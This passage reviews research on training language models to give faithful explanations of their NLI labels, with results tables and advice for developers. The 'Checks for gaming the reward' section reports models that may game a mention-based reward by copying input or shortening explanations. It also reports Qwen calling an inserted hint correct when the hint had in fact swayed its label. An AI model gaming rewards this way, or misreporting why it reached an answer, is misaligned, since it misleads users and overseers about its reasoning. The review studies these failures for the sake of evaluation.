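Every score rose substantially on new examples from the trained tasks. On unseen tasks, Qwen scored 0.691 for inserted hints, which follow a few fixed patterns that a model can learn to recognise anywhere, but the scores for inserted words stayed close to zero. A model trained on captions will therefore probably not report influential words in contracts.

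Training on one type of insertion also helped little with the other. The largest gain on the trained tasks was for Llama, from 0.048 to 0.178. The results table lists this gain under training on hints and testing on words, but the paper's text says the model was trained on words and tested on hints, and takes the gain as evidence that it learned a general rule. If the table is right, the paper loses its main evidence for that claim.

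Cheah and colleagues also used supervised training to teach models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their label. The correlation between Qwen's answers and the truth rose from 0.239 to 0.552 for words and from −0.049 to 0.592 for hints. For Llama, the figures in the paper's text and table conflict. The training evidently didn't carry over to the models' explanations of their labels, which rarely mentioned the influences they had learned to detect and often stated that the inserted word made no difference.

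### Checks for gaming the reward

Models often earn a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage, so Cheah and colleagues looked for two ways this could happen. First, a model could copy long stretches of the input so its explanation would include the inserted word. But the share of explanation words that also appear in the prompt did not rise significantly when the models correctly mentioned an influence. Second, a model could write very little to avoid mentioning unimportant words. Explanations did become shorter, especially those that left out the insertion. This improves the score, but the shorter explanations may also omit information the reader needs.

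One of the paper's examples shows another possible trick. The premise describes a cyclist riding down a road, and the hypothesis is that he is fixing his bike. Qwen labelled the pair a contradiction, but switched to neutral when the prompt added that a colleague had said the answer was C, the letter for neutral. After training on hints, it explained that the premise doesn't mention fixing a bike, and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct."

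That sentence earned the full reward because it mentions the colleague. But it presents the hint as one the model had checked and found correct, when the hint had changed the label. A reader would probably trust the label more after reading that explanation.

The program that detects mentions also makes mistakes, because it matches only forms of the inserted word. In another pair, adding "educated" to the hypothesis "There are several people" changed Qwen's label. Before training, Qwen's explanation repeated "educated" and received the reward. After training, Qwen gave the same reason but received no reward, because it wrote that the premise gives no information about anyone's "education level".

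Another problem is that Cheah and colleagues recorded influence only once, before training, although training can change which words affect the model's labels. They did not measure how much the labels had changed or whether label accuracy had fallen, and they acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the labels moving towards the old records. Recording influence again during training would fix this problem but would require more computation.

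### Training on influential words

Another approach is to find the correct explanation first and train the model to give it. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) blanked out one input word at a time to find the word whose removal most reduced the probability of the model's label. They trained Tulu 2 language models to identify that word by naming it, blanking it out, or replacing it so that the label would change.

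An explanation passed the test if editing the input accordingly did change the label. These are the pass rates on SNLI:

| What the model had to do | 7B, before | 7B, after | 13B, before | 13B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 19.9% | 45.7% | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Blank it out | 24.4% | 35.5% | 31.7% | 30.6% |
| Replace it | 7.6% | 17.0% | 24.3% | 19.2% |

The smaller model improved at all three skills, but the larger one improved only at naming the word. Naming also transferred best to new tasks. After the larger model was trained on the sentiment of social media posts, its pass rate for naming rose by 7.2 points on SNLI. The other two skills transferred poorly. On sentiment itself, training on one skill generally improved the others.

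In Doi and colleagues' results, the larger model's label accuracy on SNLI fell from 81.4% to between 65.3% and 70.3%, depending on the skill, though they report no significant loss. That is a large loss for modest gains. It may also have affected the test, since a model whose labels change easily will pass more often.

No one has shown that a model trained to name the right word will also write a faithful sentence. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) worked with full explanations, though for multiple-choice questions rather than NLI. It used a version of CC-SHAP that takes less compute, with LIME or a gradient method in place of Shapley scores. It also compared word rankings instead of the scores themselves, because rankings separated good explanations from bad ones more clearly.

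For each answer, the model wrote five explanations, and their scores varied widely. On ECQA, with Llama-3.1-8B and LIME, the worst of the five had an average rank correlation of 0.05 with the answer and the best had 0.32. Admoni and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train the model to favour the best explanation over the worst. This improved the scores without reducing accuracy, and the gains carried over to other datasets. Supervised training on the same data improved the scores less.

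However, training a model to look consistent when words were scored with LIME did not make it look more consistent when they were scored with the gradient method, and vice versa. It is therefore unclear whether the training made the explanations more faithful or only better suited to one measure.

### Whether better scores on one test carry over to others

In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a framework called FaithMATE to examine whether training a model on one faithfulness test affects its scores on others. They had three language models write several chains of reasoning for each question, scored the chains with one test, and trained each model to prefer the best chain to the worst. Then they scored the trained models on the other tests.

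Four of the tests alter the reasoning by cutting it short, adding a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with meaningless symbols. A fifth, the unlearning test, trains the model to forget the knowledge in one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. The sixth, CC-SHAP, was too slow to train on, so it was used only for evaluation.

| Trained on | Evaluated on | Cases that improved |
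|---|---|---|
| One of the four alteration tests | Another of the four | 96 of 144 |
| One of the four alteration tests | The unlearning test | 40 of 48 |
| The unlearning test | An alteration test or CC-SHAP | 47 of 55 |

The first and last rows combine results for two question-answering datasets. If training had no effect on the other tests, about half of the cases would still improve by chance, so 96 of 144 is a fairly weak result. The unlearning test was the most reliable one to train on.

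The gains were also small, averaging 0.020 with DPO and 0.013 with supervised training across all tests, on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1.

Some tests conflict. Training on the added-mistake test worsened the rewording score in 8 of 12 cases. A model passes the added-mistake test if adding a mistake to its reasoning changes its answer, and it passes the rewording test if harmless rewording leaves the answer the same. A model that becomes more sensitive to its own text can therefore do better on the added-mistake test but worse on the rewording test.

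Sun and colleagues also combined models by adding together the weight changes from separate training runs. On one dataset, Llama scored 0.121 on the test that cuts the reasoning short, and 0.148 after training on that test. Merging this model with one trained on the meaningless-symbols test raised the score to 0.376, but the merged model did worse than the original Llama on the rewording test.

All of this work concerns chains of reasoning for multiple-choice questions. The four alteration tests don't apply to short NLI explanations written after the label, because those explanations can't influence the label. In either setting, a developer who trains on one faithfulness score needs at least one different test to find out whether anything else improved.

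### What a developer can do now

The options depend on how much access the developer has to the model.

A developer who designs and trains the system can build highlights into it, as G-TEx does. For T5, G-TEx's graph layer adds less than 0.3% to the model's size, and extracting the highlights takes under 15 milliseconds per sentence pair. The highlights should come from the network that chooses the label, and the developer should check them with deletion tests before using them. G-TEx only works on models with a separate part for reading the input, which most current language models lack.

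If a model's weights are open, a developer can train it with the reward method of Cheah and colleagues, which took about 60 hours per model on one consumer graphics card. The inserted words should resemble the shortcuts that worry the developer, because the training transferred poorly to other insertions. It would also be wise to update the influence records during training and to monitor label accuracy.

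The developer can keep the labels exactly as they are by using the original model to predict them and training a copy to write the explanations. Admoni and colleagues tested this setup in their experiments. Another option, which takes less compute, is to skip training, generate five explanations for each label and keep the one that scores best on a consistency measure.

A developer who can query a model only through an interface, without access to its weights, can still find out which words affect its prediction by deleting them one at a time. The stick pair has 14 words, so this takes 15 requests, including one for the unaltered pair. The developer could then list the influential words in a prompt and ask for an explanation that accounts for them, but the explanation might still give a made-up reason for their importance.

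It is safer to report the measurement separately, next to the model's explanation: "Without the word 'empty-handed', the model's label changes from contradiction to neutral." This sentence is true whatever happens inside the model, and would alert a reader to a possible shortcut. Deleting one word at a time can still miss influences that appear only when the developer deletes two words together.
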